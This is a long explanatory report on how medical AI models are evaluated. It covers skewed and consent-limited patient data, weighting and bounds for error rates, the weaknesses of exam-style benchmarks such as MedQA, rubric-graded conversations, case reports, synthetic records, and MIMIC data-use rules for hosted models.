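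A hospital that wants to release records has to pay for software to remove identifiers, staff to check the results and often a lawyer or an outside expert. Large research hospitals can afford this more easily than small ones. Centres across the United States need more resources to contribute to diverse data sets, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined 74 studies published between 2015 and 2019 that used US patients' data to train deep-learning systems for diagnosis. In 56 of them, at least one group of patients came from an identifiable state. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14, and no other state in more than five. Thirty-four states didn't appear, though some of their patients may have been in the other 18 studies, which used only multi-state collections. Stanford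 HAI reports that about 60% of the studies with identifiable locations relied entirely on California, Massachusetts and New York. Only about a fifth of Americans live in those three states.

These figures describe training data, but developers often split one hospital's records into a training set and a test set, so the test set covers the same narrow geographic range.

Newer public data have widened the range of patients and hospitals only a little. According to Stanford HAI, the vast majority of published results on language models in health care rest on MIMIC or on private data. Stanford has released three more data sets, with a combined 25,991 patients, which follow patients for longer than MIMIC does. But all three come from Stanford's own health system in California, and MIMIC comes from one hospital in Massachusetts.

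The concentration is similar worldwide. *InclusionMed* (2026) lists 388 medical benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026, of which 37% came from US institutions and 32% from Chinese ones. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that patients in the studies that gave a location came from 33 countries, none of them low-income, and that the Chinese and US patients came mostly from affluent areas.

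The number of public data sets also overstates their variety. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) reviewed 45 public collections with 47,049 scans and found that half the scans were reused from earlier collections. The hospitals that release data may also have unusually good equipment. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) notes that public brain scans often come from research-oriented or well-resourced clinics and tend to be of higher quality, while poorer routine scans are scarce. Tests that use such scans are therefore likely to be too easy.

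US privacy law allows a broader test. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a trial of software that looks for bleeding in the brain and blocked arteries. The scans for the bleeding test came from 204 cities in 44 states, and the study didn't need patients' written consent.

### Patients who refuse or are never asked

Under an opt-in system, researchers can use a record only if the patient agrees. Under an opt-out system, they can use it unless the patient objects. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of how patients respond, including an Australian trial that compared the two systems. In that trial, Berry and colleagues asked 1,129 mothers for permission to link their babies' vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned each mother to one of the systems.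 Researchers could use the records of 21% of the opt-in group and 96% of the opt-out group.

Few of the mothers objected. In the opt-in group, 120 of 564 replied, and all of them agreed. The other 444 never answered, so the opt-in system lost most of its records. In the opt-out group, 25 of 565 objected. Mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In the opt-out group, education made no significant difference.

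The way researchers ask also affects how many patients agree. De Man and colleagues pooled the opt-in results and found that 57% of patients agreed when asked by post and 86% when asked in person or by telephone.

*Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) pooled 17 studies with 161,604 eligible patients, of whom 66.9% consented. Participants differed from non-participants, but in no consistent direction. They had more illness or disability than non-participants in two studies and less in two others. A tester therefore can't assume that a test set of consenting patients is too easy or too hard.

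In five of the 17 studies, researchers couldn't ask every eligible patient for consent, for example because a doctor had to approve the contact first or the patient was unavailable. Kho and colleagues point out that this problem needs a different remedy from refusal, because researchers could reach some of these patients with better planning.

A New Zealand breast cancer register shows how much a small amount of missing consent can distort a data set. Of 9,244 women with invasive cancer, 962 had not consented, either because they declined or because nobody offered them the form. Of these, 13% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who consented. That is roughly 125 women with advanced cancer who had not consented and 250 who had. A test set limited to consenting patients would leave out about 10% of all the women but about a third of those with advanced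 cancer.

### Who opts out in England

In England, 5.62% of patients had used the national data opt-out by 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. The rate can change quickly. In 2021 the government announced a central database of general practice records, and 1.3 million people opted out in June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that this raised the rate from 2.8% to 5.0% in a month.

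At the end of that month, the rate was 6.4% among people in their thirties, 2.8% among people aged 90 or over, and 1.4% among children under 10. It was 5.5% among women and 4.4% among men. Across local health areas, it ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to poverty.

Tazare and colleagues had no data on ethnicity. Piel, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, report that 4.6% of Black hospital outpatients had opted out under an earlier system, compared with 2.9% of white and 1.9% of Asian outpatients. Some of these people may not have chosen to opt out. Twenty-four general practices had opt-out rates above 50%, and Piel and colleagues question whether all the patients at practices with extreme rates had asked to opt out.

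The current opt-out rate could also go much higher. In the May 2026 survey by Understanding Patient Data, 27% of respondents thought they had already opted out, and 36% hadn't known they could.

These choices affect RAMSEs, a test set of eye scans and records from 85,444 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The hospital built it mainly to test an AI model that diagnoses diseases of the central retina (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*). The opt-out need not cover anonymised data, but RAMSEs leaves out everyone who has opted out, about 7% of people in its London catchment area. Ong and colleagues say they can't fully describe or adjust for the effect because they have no records from the missing patients.

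General practices' choices about sharing data exclude far more patients than the opt-out does. Only 2,428 of the UK's 7,660 general practices (32%) have asked to contribute to the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a major research database, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026).

### Records withheld by rule

In late 2013, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, stopped giving researchers claims that mentioned a substance use disorder. It did so because of privacy concerns, and addiction records have special federal protection under 42 CFR Part 2. The change removed about 4.5% of inpatient Medicare claims and 8% of inpatient Medicaid claims from key research files, according to The Incidental Economist's *In NEJM*.

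It also removed much of the evidence about other diseases. If a hospital patient's claim listed both hepatitis C and drug addiction, the agency withheld the entire claim, including the hepatitis diagnosis. According to MDedge, Rough and colleagues found in 2016 that this reduced the rate of inpatient diagnoses by 57% for hepatitis C, 49% for cirrhosis, 38% for depression and 24% for HIV. The drop in outpatient diagnoses was smaller, and statistically significant only for anxiety.

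These gaps can also put errors in the answer key. The man's other claims stay in the file, so he appears not to have hepatitis C. If a model correctly predicts that he has it, the test may count the prediction as a false alarm.

Diagnoses unrelated to substance use hardly changed, so the missing claims could ruin a test of a cirrhosis model but barely affect a test of a model for an unrelated condition.

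### Reweighting an unbalanced test set

A test set can include every group of patients but in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model errs on 4% of urban patients and 12% of rural patients, and the test set has 700 urban and 300 rural patients. The model makes 28 errors on the urban patients and 36 on the rural ones, 64 in all, so its error rate on the test is 6.4%. At a hospital where 40% of patients are urban and 60% rural, its error rate would be

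0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%

The tester can calculate this figure without new patients by weighting the existing ones. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the deployment population divided by its share of the test set. Urban patients get a weight of 40/70, or about 0.57, and rural patients get 60/30, or 2. The 28 urban errors then count as 16 and the 36 rural errors as 72, for a total of 88 errors per 1,000 patients.

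For any number of groups, the formula is

R_D = π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + … + πₖRₖ

where π is each group's share of the deployment population and R is the model's error rate on that group.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the result depends heavily on the smaller rural group. A common rule of thumb is to divide the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 700, so the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much precision as 700 patients in the right proportions.

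The method also works only if the rural patients in the test resemble rural patients elsewhere. If the 300 in the test were well enough to travel to a distant research hospital, the model's error rate on sicker rural patients could be higher than 12%, and no weight would correct for the difference.

Testers also have to know which group each patient belongs to. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% did not report the ethnic make-up of their data. In RAMSEs, ethnicity is missing for 47% of patients, mainly because the hospital did not record it or the patient did not disclose it. Testers can't reliably reweight such data by ethnicity.

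### Bounds for patients who can never be tested

Weighting fails if a group has no patients in the test set, because the weight would be the group's real share divided by zero. The tester can still calculate the best and worst cases.

Let q be the share of patients who can never enter the test, and e the model's error rate on everyone else. The tested patients contribute (1 − q)e to the overall error rate. The excluded patients contribute nothing if the model is right about all of them, and q if it is wrong about all of them. The overall error rate therefore lies between

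(1 − q)e and (1 − q)e + q

If 8% of patients are excluded and the model errs on 5% of the rest, the overall error rate is between 4.6% and 12.6%.

More data of the same kind don't help much. With 1,000 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 5% error rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.3%. With 100,000, it runs from about 4.9% to 5.1%. But even if the tester knew e exactly, the bounds would still be 8 percentage points apart, because the distance between them is always q.

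The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. If 8% of patients are excluded, one model's test error rate must be at least 8.7 points lower than another's to guarantee that it is better overall, since 0.92 × 8.7 is about 8. Most benchmark rankings depend on much smaller differences.

The extremes are unlikely, since few models are wrong about every patient in a group. A tester can narrow the range by assuming how often the model errs on the excluded patients, but the narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption. For example, if the error rate for excluded patients is between one and three times the rate for the rest, the overall error rate is between 5.0% and 5.8%.

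Testing the model on a small sample of the excluded patients works better. Suppose a hospital gets permission to test it on 100 of them, chosen at random, and it errs on 10. The 95% confidence interval for that group is about 5% to 18%, which puts the overall error rate between about 5.0% and 6.0%. Adding these 100 patients narrows the overall range more than adding another 100,000 like those already in the test.

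### What happens to small groups

Patients in the data can still disappear from the results because few others are like them. If only two people in a district have a rare disease, a neighbour might recognise them in a published table. Publishers therefore often delete rare values or merge them into larger groups, a practice called small-group suppression. RAMSEs does both, according to Ong and colleagues.

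Suppression makes it harder to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. If the publisher deletes a group, the tester can't calculate an error rate for it. If the publisher merges groups, for example by combining everyone aged 90 or over, the average can hide a high error rate in one of the original groups.

The publisher may also have to hide larger groups. If a table lists 500 patients in total and 492 in the named groups, anyone can work out that the hidden group has eight. To prevent this, the publisher has to hide a second group or the total.

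A single hospital loses little information by hiding a very small group, because results from a handful of patients are weak evidence of a model's error rate. If a model with a true error rate of r is tested on ten patients, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is 5% when r is about 26%. A perfect result on ten patients is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

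The loss is much greater when several hospitals combine their data. If ten hospitals each have ten such patients, together they have 100, and a perfect result would rule out error rates above 3%. But if each hospital suppresses its own ten before sharing, the combined test has none. Suppressing small groups after combining the data would avoid this, but someone would have to hold the unsuppressed records.

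Patient groups are often small because the study is small, rather than because of privacy rules. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered studies of AI in health care and found that 35% of trials enrol fewer than 100 people. A group that makes up 10% of the patients in such a trial will usually have fewer than ten members. Companies also rarely disclose who was in their data. According to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026), only 3.6% of US regulatory files for AI medical devices include race or ethnicity.

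### When missing patients change the score

An unrepresentative test set still gives the right error rate if the model errs equally often on included and excluded patients. For example, if a model errs on 5% of both urban and rural patients, the proportion of each in the test set doesn't affect the result. Showing that a group is missing therefore doesn't prove that the measured error rate is wrong.

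In some tests, researchers have found that a model's errors differ between groups of patients. *CheXclusion* (2021) tested neural networks that look for 14 findings on chest X-rays from three public data sets. It compared the groups by true positive rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies. VentureBeat reports that the study found bias against certain groups by sex, race and socioeconomic status. Performance can also vary between hospitals, as it did for Epic's updated sepsis model.

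Other evidence is more reassuring. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports that the brain-scan software worked well on an unusually wide range of US patients, though a good overall result doesn't show that it worked equally well in every state.

Researchers and campaigners disagree about the effect of the English opt-out. The privacy campaign group medConfidential argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that if opt-outs had a material effect, researchers would have seen it in the data set built during the pandemic and complained loudly. But an effect can go unnoticed if nobody has the missing records for comparison. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers can't measure or adequately correct the effect with the data available to them.

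At present opt-out rates, the effect on an overall score is probably small. If 5.6% of patients opt out and a model errs on 10% of them but on 5% of the rest, its true error rate is 5.3%, but a test without the opted-out patients would measure 5%. Tazare and colleagues note that research databases without these patients broadly matched the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation in May 2021, before that year's surge in opt-outs. The effect could be much larger in a place like Oldham, or for a disease whose patients opt out unusually often.

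Missing patients can also distort one measure and leave another unchanged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy patients. Its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) is 80%, and its precision (the share of flagged patients who are sick) is 47%. If 20 of the sick patients opt out, and the model would have flagged 16 of them, sensitivity is still 80%. But the flagged group now has 64 sick patients and the same 90 healthy ones, so precision falls to 42%.

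Sensitivity changes too if the missing patients are easier or harder to diagnose than the others. In the New Zealand register, the women who had not given consent were more likely to have advanced cancer. A model that reads scans would probably find advanced cancer more easily than early cancer, so a test without those women would understate the model's sensitivity.

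## Exam questions, written cases and synthetic records as substitutes

A developer who can't get patient records can still test a system, usually on licensing exam questions, conversations written for the test, published case reports or synthetic records, which describe patients who don't exist. Most of this material is easy to share, but a system that scores well on it may not do as well with real patients.

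### How often tests use real records

A 2024 JAMA review by Bedi and colleagues covered 519 studies that evaluated language models in health care. Only 5% used real patient data, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions.

A later review found that a much larger share of studies used real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (22.7%) used real patient data, 1,857 (40.3%) used simulated scenarios and 1,704 (37.0%) used exam-style tasks. The two reviews covered different periods and used different methods, so the difference between their figures doesn't prove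 that testing improved this quickly. A study that uses real data can also be a weak test. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter of all 4,609 studies had a sample of fewer than 30.

Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers used public benchmarks made from medical exams, and in the other 40% they used hospital data.

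*Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Chen and colleagues, audited 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria. A language model proposed a score from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected the scores. Only 21 benchmarks (38%) used highly realistic scenarios. Fifty did not test whether a model copes with small changes to its input, and 51 did not test whether it can express uncertainty. Forty-nine did nothing about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. The audit relied on public documents, so it may have missed checks that developers made but never described.

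### What an exam question leaves out

The most popular exam benchmark is MedQA, which takes its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each item has a short description of a patient, a question and a list of possible answers. An examiner might turn the mayor's illness into something like this:

> A 91-year-old woman has had a fever and a hot, swollen cheek for two days. Her heart rate is 118 and her blood pressure is 84/50. Which diagnosis best explains her condition?

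Every detail in the exam question is there for a reason, and the right diagnosis is among the answer choices. The mayor's real chart holds nine days of hourly readings, most of them irrelevant to any one decision. A system reading it has to find the relevant ones and identify what nobody has measured yet.

Alaa and colleagues also question the reason for using these exams. Medical schools and regulators use them to check that a person has the basic knowledge to start practising, and researchers have studied how doctors' exam scores relate to their later careers. Nobody has shown that the same relationship holds for a language model.

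Some of the questions are faulty. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* found many MedQA items that refer to an image the benchmark doesn't include. It also cites earlier work that found errors in the answer key.

MedQA no longer separates the best models. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, now long superseded, scored 96% on it. Exam-style questions can still be hard, but that doesn't make them realistic. In *Medmarks* (2026), Warner, Grandhi and colleagues ran 61 models on 30 open benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA and 24% on MedXpertQA, which asks specialist-level questions.

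### MedQA scores against real hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on hospital records. They translated the right answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. They then searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten progress notes (doctors' regular updates on a patient) that gave the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For example, they matched a question whose answer was appendicitis with notes on ten patients whose doctors had recorded that diagnosis.

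The table gives the share of exam questions and matched cases that seven language models, all now outdated, answered correctly. The fourth column, which Alaa and colleagues call α, gives the share for only those cases matched to questions the model had answered correctly. If MedQA predicted real performance perfectly, α would be close to 1.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer (β) |
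|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows approximately from the others. If m is a model's MedQA score, its accuracy on all the real cases is

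m × α + (1 − m) × β

and this can be solved for β.

Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam. Even after a right exam answer, the best model was right on only 56% of the matching cases. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA is a weak predictor, because models were only a little more accurate on cases matching a right exam answer than on all real cases. That comparison understates the link, since the first group of cases is part of the second. Comparing cases that matched right exam answers with cases that matched wrong ones gives mixed results. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the former and about 9% of the latter, so its exam answers did indicate which topics it could handle. For GPT-4 the figures were 29% and 26%, so its exam answers gave almost no indication of which topics it could handle.

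The seven models' rankings on MedQA had almost no correlation with their rankings on the real cases. Llama 3, for example, came sixth on the exam but first on the real cases. A hospital that chose the model with the top exam score would have got one that was right on 36% of real cases, when another was right on 48%.

The drop in performance from exam questions to hospital cases has several possible causes. MedQA questions come with a list of possible answers, which the real cases lacked. All the models did worse on MedQA as the list grew longer, so part of the drop would probably occur with any open-ended question. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, which makes its 28% hard to interpret. The matching was also rough, because two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons.

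In a second experiment, Alaa and colleagues compared the content of the questions and the notes. They used software to pick out the medical concepts in each text, and sorted the texts into 15 kinds of clinical situation, such as making a diagnosis or managing a treatment. The real notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

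*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* also compares models' scores on exam questions and hospital records. On its MIMIC-IV benchmark, which tests the choice of procedures as well as prescriptions, GPT-5 averaged 64% and Gemini 3 Pro 61%, though newer models have since replaced both. Exam gains didn't always carry over to the records. Extra medical training raised one small Google model's MedQA score from 46% to 60% but lowered its score on the hospital cases from 37% to 27%. However, all nine medical models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 improved on both tests.

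### Emergency cases, then and now

An exam question also gives the candidate every fact needed to answer it. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model has to ask for the facts. The study used the MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The model first read the history of the illness. It could then request a physical examination, laboratory results and scans before giving a diagnosis. In an easier version, the model received everything at once.

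The models were all based on Llama 2 because MIMIC's terms of use prohibited sending the data to companies such as OpenAI. Llama 2 and two medical models built on it had matched or beaten ChatGPT on licensing exams. On 80 of the hospital cases, these models scored 16 to 25 points below four hospital doctors, even when given all the information. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

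The models did even worse when they had to gather the information themselves. Llama 2 Chat's diagnostic accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, and two other models fell by 11 and 13 points. They often reached a diagnosis without ordering the tests that guidelines require. They also misread test results. When Hager and colleagues gave them a laboratory value with its normal range, the three models recognised low values 26% to 70% of the time.

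Newer models have scored higher. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 546 MIMIC-IV emergency admissions covering 12 diseases to test agents that similarly request findings step by step. The agents based on language models diagnosed 86.1% to 91.7% of the admissions correctly. The best, which used Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 91% and 99% on each of Hager and colleagues' four diseases. In an earlier study, four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 comparable admissions. The agents did much worse on some diseases, scoring 37% to 53% on pneumonia, although there were only 21 pneumonia cases.

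In a study published in Science in April 2026, a preview version of o1 read the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates. Adam Rodman, a co-author, told NPR that it "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients*.

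Poor results on hospital text in 2024 therefore partly reflected the limits of the models of the time. But the Science study took its cases from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. Its results show that good models can diagnose from that hospital's records, though they could do better or worse elsewhere.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks up to August 2025, reports that models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. Those ranges are hard to compare because they come from different tasks with different scoring. A score of 60% on a conversation test doesn't mean 40% of the answers were wrong. The review also cites a fairer comparison that changed only the format. Diagnostic accuracy was 82% when models read a written case and 62.7% when they had to get the facts by talking with a patient.

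### Conversations graded by rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of multiple-choice questions. 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it and wrote the grading criteria. The conversations only simulate real clinical encounters, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*.

Suppose the mayor writes to a chatbot that her cheek is red and hot and that she keeps shivering. A rubric written by a physician might award points for telling her to seek urgent care and asking whether she feels confused, and deduct points for advising her to wait a week. The model under test replies, and a second model, called the judge, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score depends on the points earned.

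A written case can test things that MedQA can't, such as whether a model asks for missing information. But the patient doesn't exist, so there is no outcome to check the advice against. A good score means the reply contained what physicians thought it should. The test also leaves out what the person does with the advice, a step that went badly wrong in the trial with lay users that Raman and colleagues reanalysed.

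The choice of judge can change the score more than a new model would. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* had two judges grade the same set of replies from one small model to 500 HealthBench conversations. The official judge, GPT-4.1, scored the replies 0.247, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored them 0.420. Warner and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, so their HealthBench scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

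A model with a high average score can still give dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the leading models' average HealthBench score doubled within a year, but their performance fell by a third in the worst case. The models still handled emergencies unreliably.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians do. GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring product. It is unclear how much of the 11-point gain comes from the product rather than from the way the benchmark works.

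### Published case reports

Doctors publish accounts of individual patients in medical journals, and benchmark developers turn these accounts into test cases. MedR-Bench, for example, contains 1,453 cases from open-access articles. A model has to recommend examinations, make a diagnosis and plan the treatment. Because the cases describe real people, they include combinations of symptoms that an examiner might never think of.

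Doctors rarely publish case reports on ordinary cases. They also write the reports after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to include the details that led to it and leave out those that pointed elsewhere. The reports are on the internet, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

The mix of patients in a test set matters most when measuring how many of a model's warnings are false. Suppose a test set has 100 reports of patients with headaches and high blood pressure, 50 of whom have a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. A model flags 90% of the patients who have the tumour and 10% of those who don't. That is 45 patients with the tumour and 5 without, so 90% of its warnings are right. Now suppose the same model, with the same error rates, is used at a clinic that sees 5,000 people with these symptoms, 10 of whom have the tumour. It flags 9 of the 10, but also 499 of the others,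 so fewer than 2% of its warnings are right.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic records look like hospital data and can fill the same tables. Some developers produce them with rule-based programs such as Synthea, which simulates a person's life step by step using published statistics and care guidelines. It might give a 91-year-old a skin infection, let the infection turn into sepsis with a certain probability, and then add a raised heart rate and a course of antibiotics. Developers can build such records without access to any patient's chart, but the records contain only what somebody thought to program. If no rule covers a nurse who enters a weight in pounds where the system expects kilograms, no synthetic record will contain that error.

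Other developers train a generative model on real records. The model learns which values tend to occur together, such as a high heart rate and a fever, and then produces records of synthetic patients with similar patterns. It captures many details that nobody would write down as a rule, but it also reproduces the gaps in its training records. If de-identification removed the months from dates, the model can't learn that flu admissions rise in winter. If an agency withheld claims that mention addiction, too few of the synthetic patients will have hepatitis C.

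Synthetic records can omit rare cases even when the real records include them. A generator trained on 50,000 ordinary patients and two with an unusual disease has few examples of the disease, so it may blend those two with more common patients or never produce anyone like them. A generator that reproduces a rare patient's record exactly has leaked it, so careful developers limit how much any one patient can influence the generator. This privacy protection also makes the rare disease even less likely to appear in the test.

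A model's overall score may barely change when a generator produces too few rare cases. Suppose 2% of real sepsis patients have an unusual form of the illness, and a model misses 40% of them but only 5% of the rest. It misses 5.7% of real patients overall. If the generator produces the unusual form in only 0.2% of patients, the model misses 5.1% of the synthetic ones. But a test set of 10,000 synthetic sepsis patients would contain 20 unusual cases instead of 200. If the model misses 8 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on them runs from about 19% to 64%. Generating more patients would narrow the interval, but they would all be variations on what the generator had already learned.

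Developers can check a synthetic test set by running several models on both synthetic and real patient records and comparing the scores. The models' ranking matters as well as their average score. If model A beats model B by 90% to 85% on synthetic records but loses by 78% to 82% on real ones, a hospital relying on the synthetic test would choose the worse model. The MedCheck list includes whether developers have validated their synthetic data. The comparison requires real records, so someone with access to them still has to do it.

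Some tests combine real medical facts with a synthetic conversation. One test replayed more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department for MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. Virtual patients answered MIRA's questions from their documented medical histories, according to TU Dresden. MIRA diagnosed nearly 88% of the cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*. However, these virtual patients can mention only what a doctor wrote down, while a real patient might forget a symptom or describe it confusingly.

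### What substitutes do better

The first advantage of substitutes over real patient records is that anyone can use them. Warner and colleagues built Medmarks partly because MedHELM, a well-known suite with more realistic tasks, relies largely on private data that outsiders can't obtain. Any researcher can rerun Medmarks on a new model, read the questions and find the faulty ones. The drawback is that public questions can end up in a model's training data.

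Alaa and colleagues criticize MedQA, but they too defend benchmarks. Testing whether a model improves care usually means installing it in a health system, which most researchers can't do. Alaa's group expects benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce results, and wants developers to check the benchmarks against real records first.

Written cases can also cover emergencies that a sample of records would miss. If a condition affects one emergency patient in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 randomly chosen records has about a 61% chance of containing no cases (0.9999^5,000). A developer would need about 500,000 records to expect 50 cases, while a few doctors could write 50 in a few days. Developers sometimes also remove rare cases from real records. The benchmark in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* leaves out infrequent diagnoses, procedures and drugs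 to reduce noise.

A written case also lets a tester change one thing at a time, while any two real patients differ in more than one way. To find out whether a model treats men and women differently, a tester can write a case of chest pain, change only the patient's sex and compare the answers.

Records also do not always supply a better answer key than written cases, because they show what doctors did, which may not have been the best choice. Bao and colleagues report that their own agent's drug orders followed guidelines more often, in reviewers' judgment, than the treatment patients had received on their first day. A benchmark that counts the original prescription as the only right answer would mark some of those better orders wrong. For a written case, a panel of doctors can agree in advance on what the patient should receive.

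Researchers can use fifty written emergencies to estimate how often a model recognises the condition, but not how often it raises a false alarm. That depends on how the model assesses the thousands of patients who come in with similar symptoms but a less serious condition.

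## Who may run the test, and on which models

Anyone can run a public exam benchmark on any model. Tests on real records usually require a contract, even after curators have removed the identifiers and HIPAA no longer applies. The contract limits who may use the records and, in practice, which AI models they can test.

### The MIMIC agreement

To get MIMIC, a researcher must apply to the PhysioNet archive, complete training in HIPAA and in the protection of human research subjects, state the general purpose of the work, and sign a data use agreement. The researcher promises to keep the data secure, not to try to identify any patient or institution, and to report any detail that might identify someone.

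Researchers also promise not to share access with anyone else. A researcher can't email 100 test cases to a colleague; the colleague has to apply separately.

The agreement allows only "lawful use in scientific research". A university team comparing sepsis models clearly qualifies, but a hospital that only wants to choose between two products, or a vendor that wants a figure for its sales brochure, might not. HIPAA, by contrast, requires less paperwork when a hospital uses its own charts to check a product privately than when it uses them for research.

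Researchers who publish their results must also release their code. Outsiders can then see how the test worked, but they need their own access to MIMIC to repeat it.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for keeping such conditions on de-identified records. A discharge summary may describe an unusual combination of diseases, which someone with outside information could use to narrow down who the patient is.

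### Sending records to a hosted model

Many of the strongest language models run only on computers owned by their developer or a cloud company. Testing one of these models on MIMIC therefore means sending patients' notes to a company that has not signed the agreement.

Sending MIMIC data to OpenAI used to violate MIMIC's agreement because OpenAI stored all inputs as training data, according to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023). From January 2023, researchers could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud instead.

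PhysioNet has issued two notices on the subject, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) and *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025). Both are based on the agreement's ban on sharing, but the advice changed.

| | April 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred route | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, or Anthropic's Claude | Models on the researcher's own computers, "strongly recommended" |
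| Conditions for outside services | Opting out of human review on Azure, and of data sharing for some Google features | No retention of data, no use for training and no human review |
| Who judges whether a service is acceptable | PhysioNet suggests four | The researcher; PhysioNet endorses none |

The condition about human review exists because Microsoft may otherwise have people read prompts to look for misuse. A researcher who has promised not to share the data has no right to allow that.

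The 2025 notice also warns that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still log or cache text internally. Researchers must not use a service unless they can fully verify what it does with data. This is hard to meet because a university team can read a company's policy but usually can't inspect its servers.

Both notices are hard to apply because they say that the agreement prohibits sending records through APIs, but then describe conditions for using services that work through APIs. A cautious researcher could conclude that every hosted model is prohibited, while another could accept any service with the right contract terms.

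A hospital can send identifiable charts to a hosted model if the company hosting it signs a business associate agreement, yet a researcher may feel unable to send the same model a de-identified version of those charts.

### How researchers have read the rules

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits tests in which a model works through a case step by step. The researchers ran every model on one local server, which they call their own data-governance choice for MIMIC text. This ruled out hosted models. Hager and colleagues had likewise limited their test of emergency diagnoses to models based on Llama 2.

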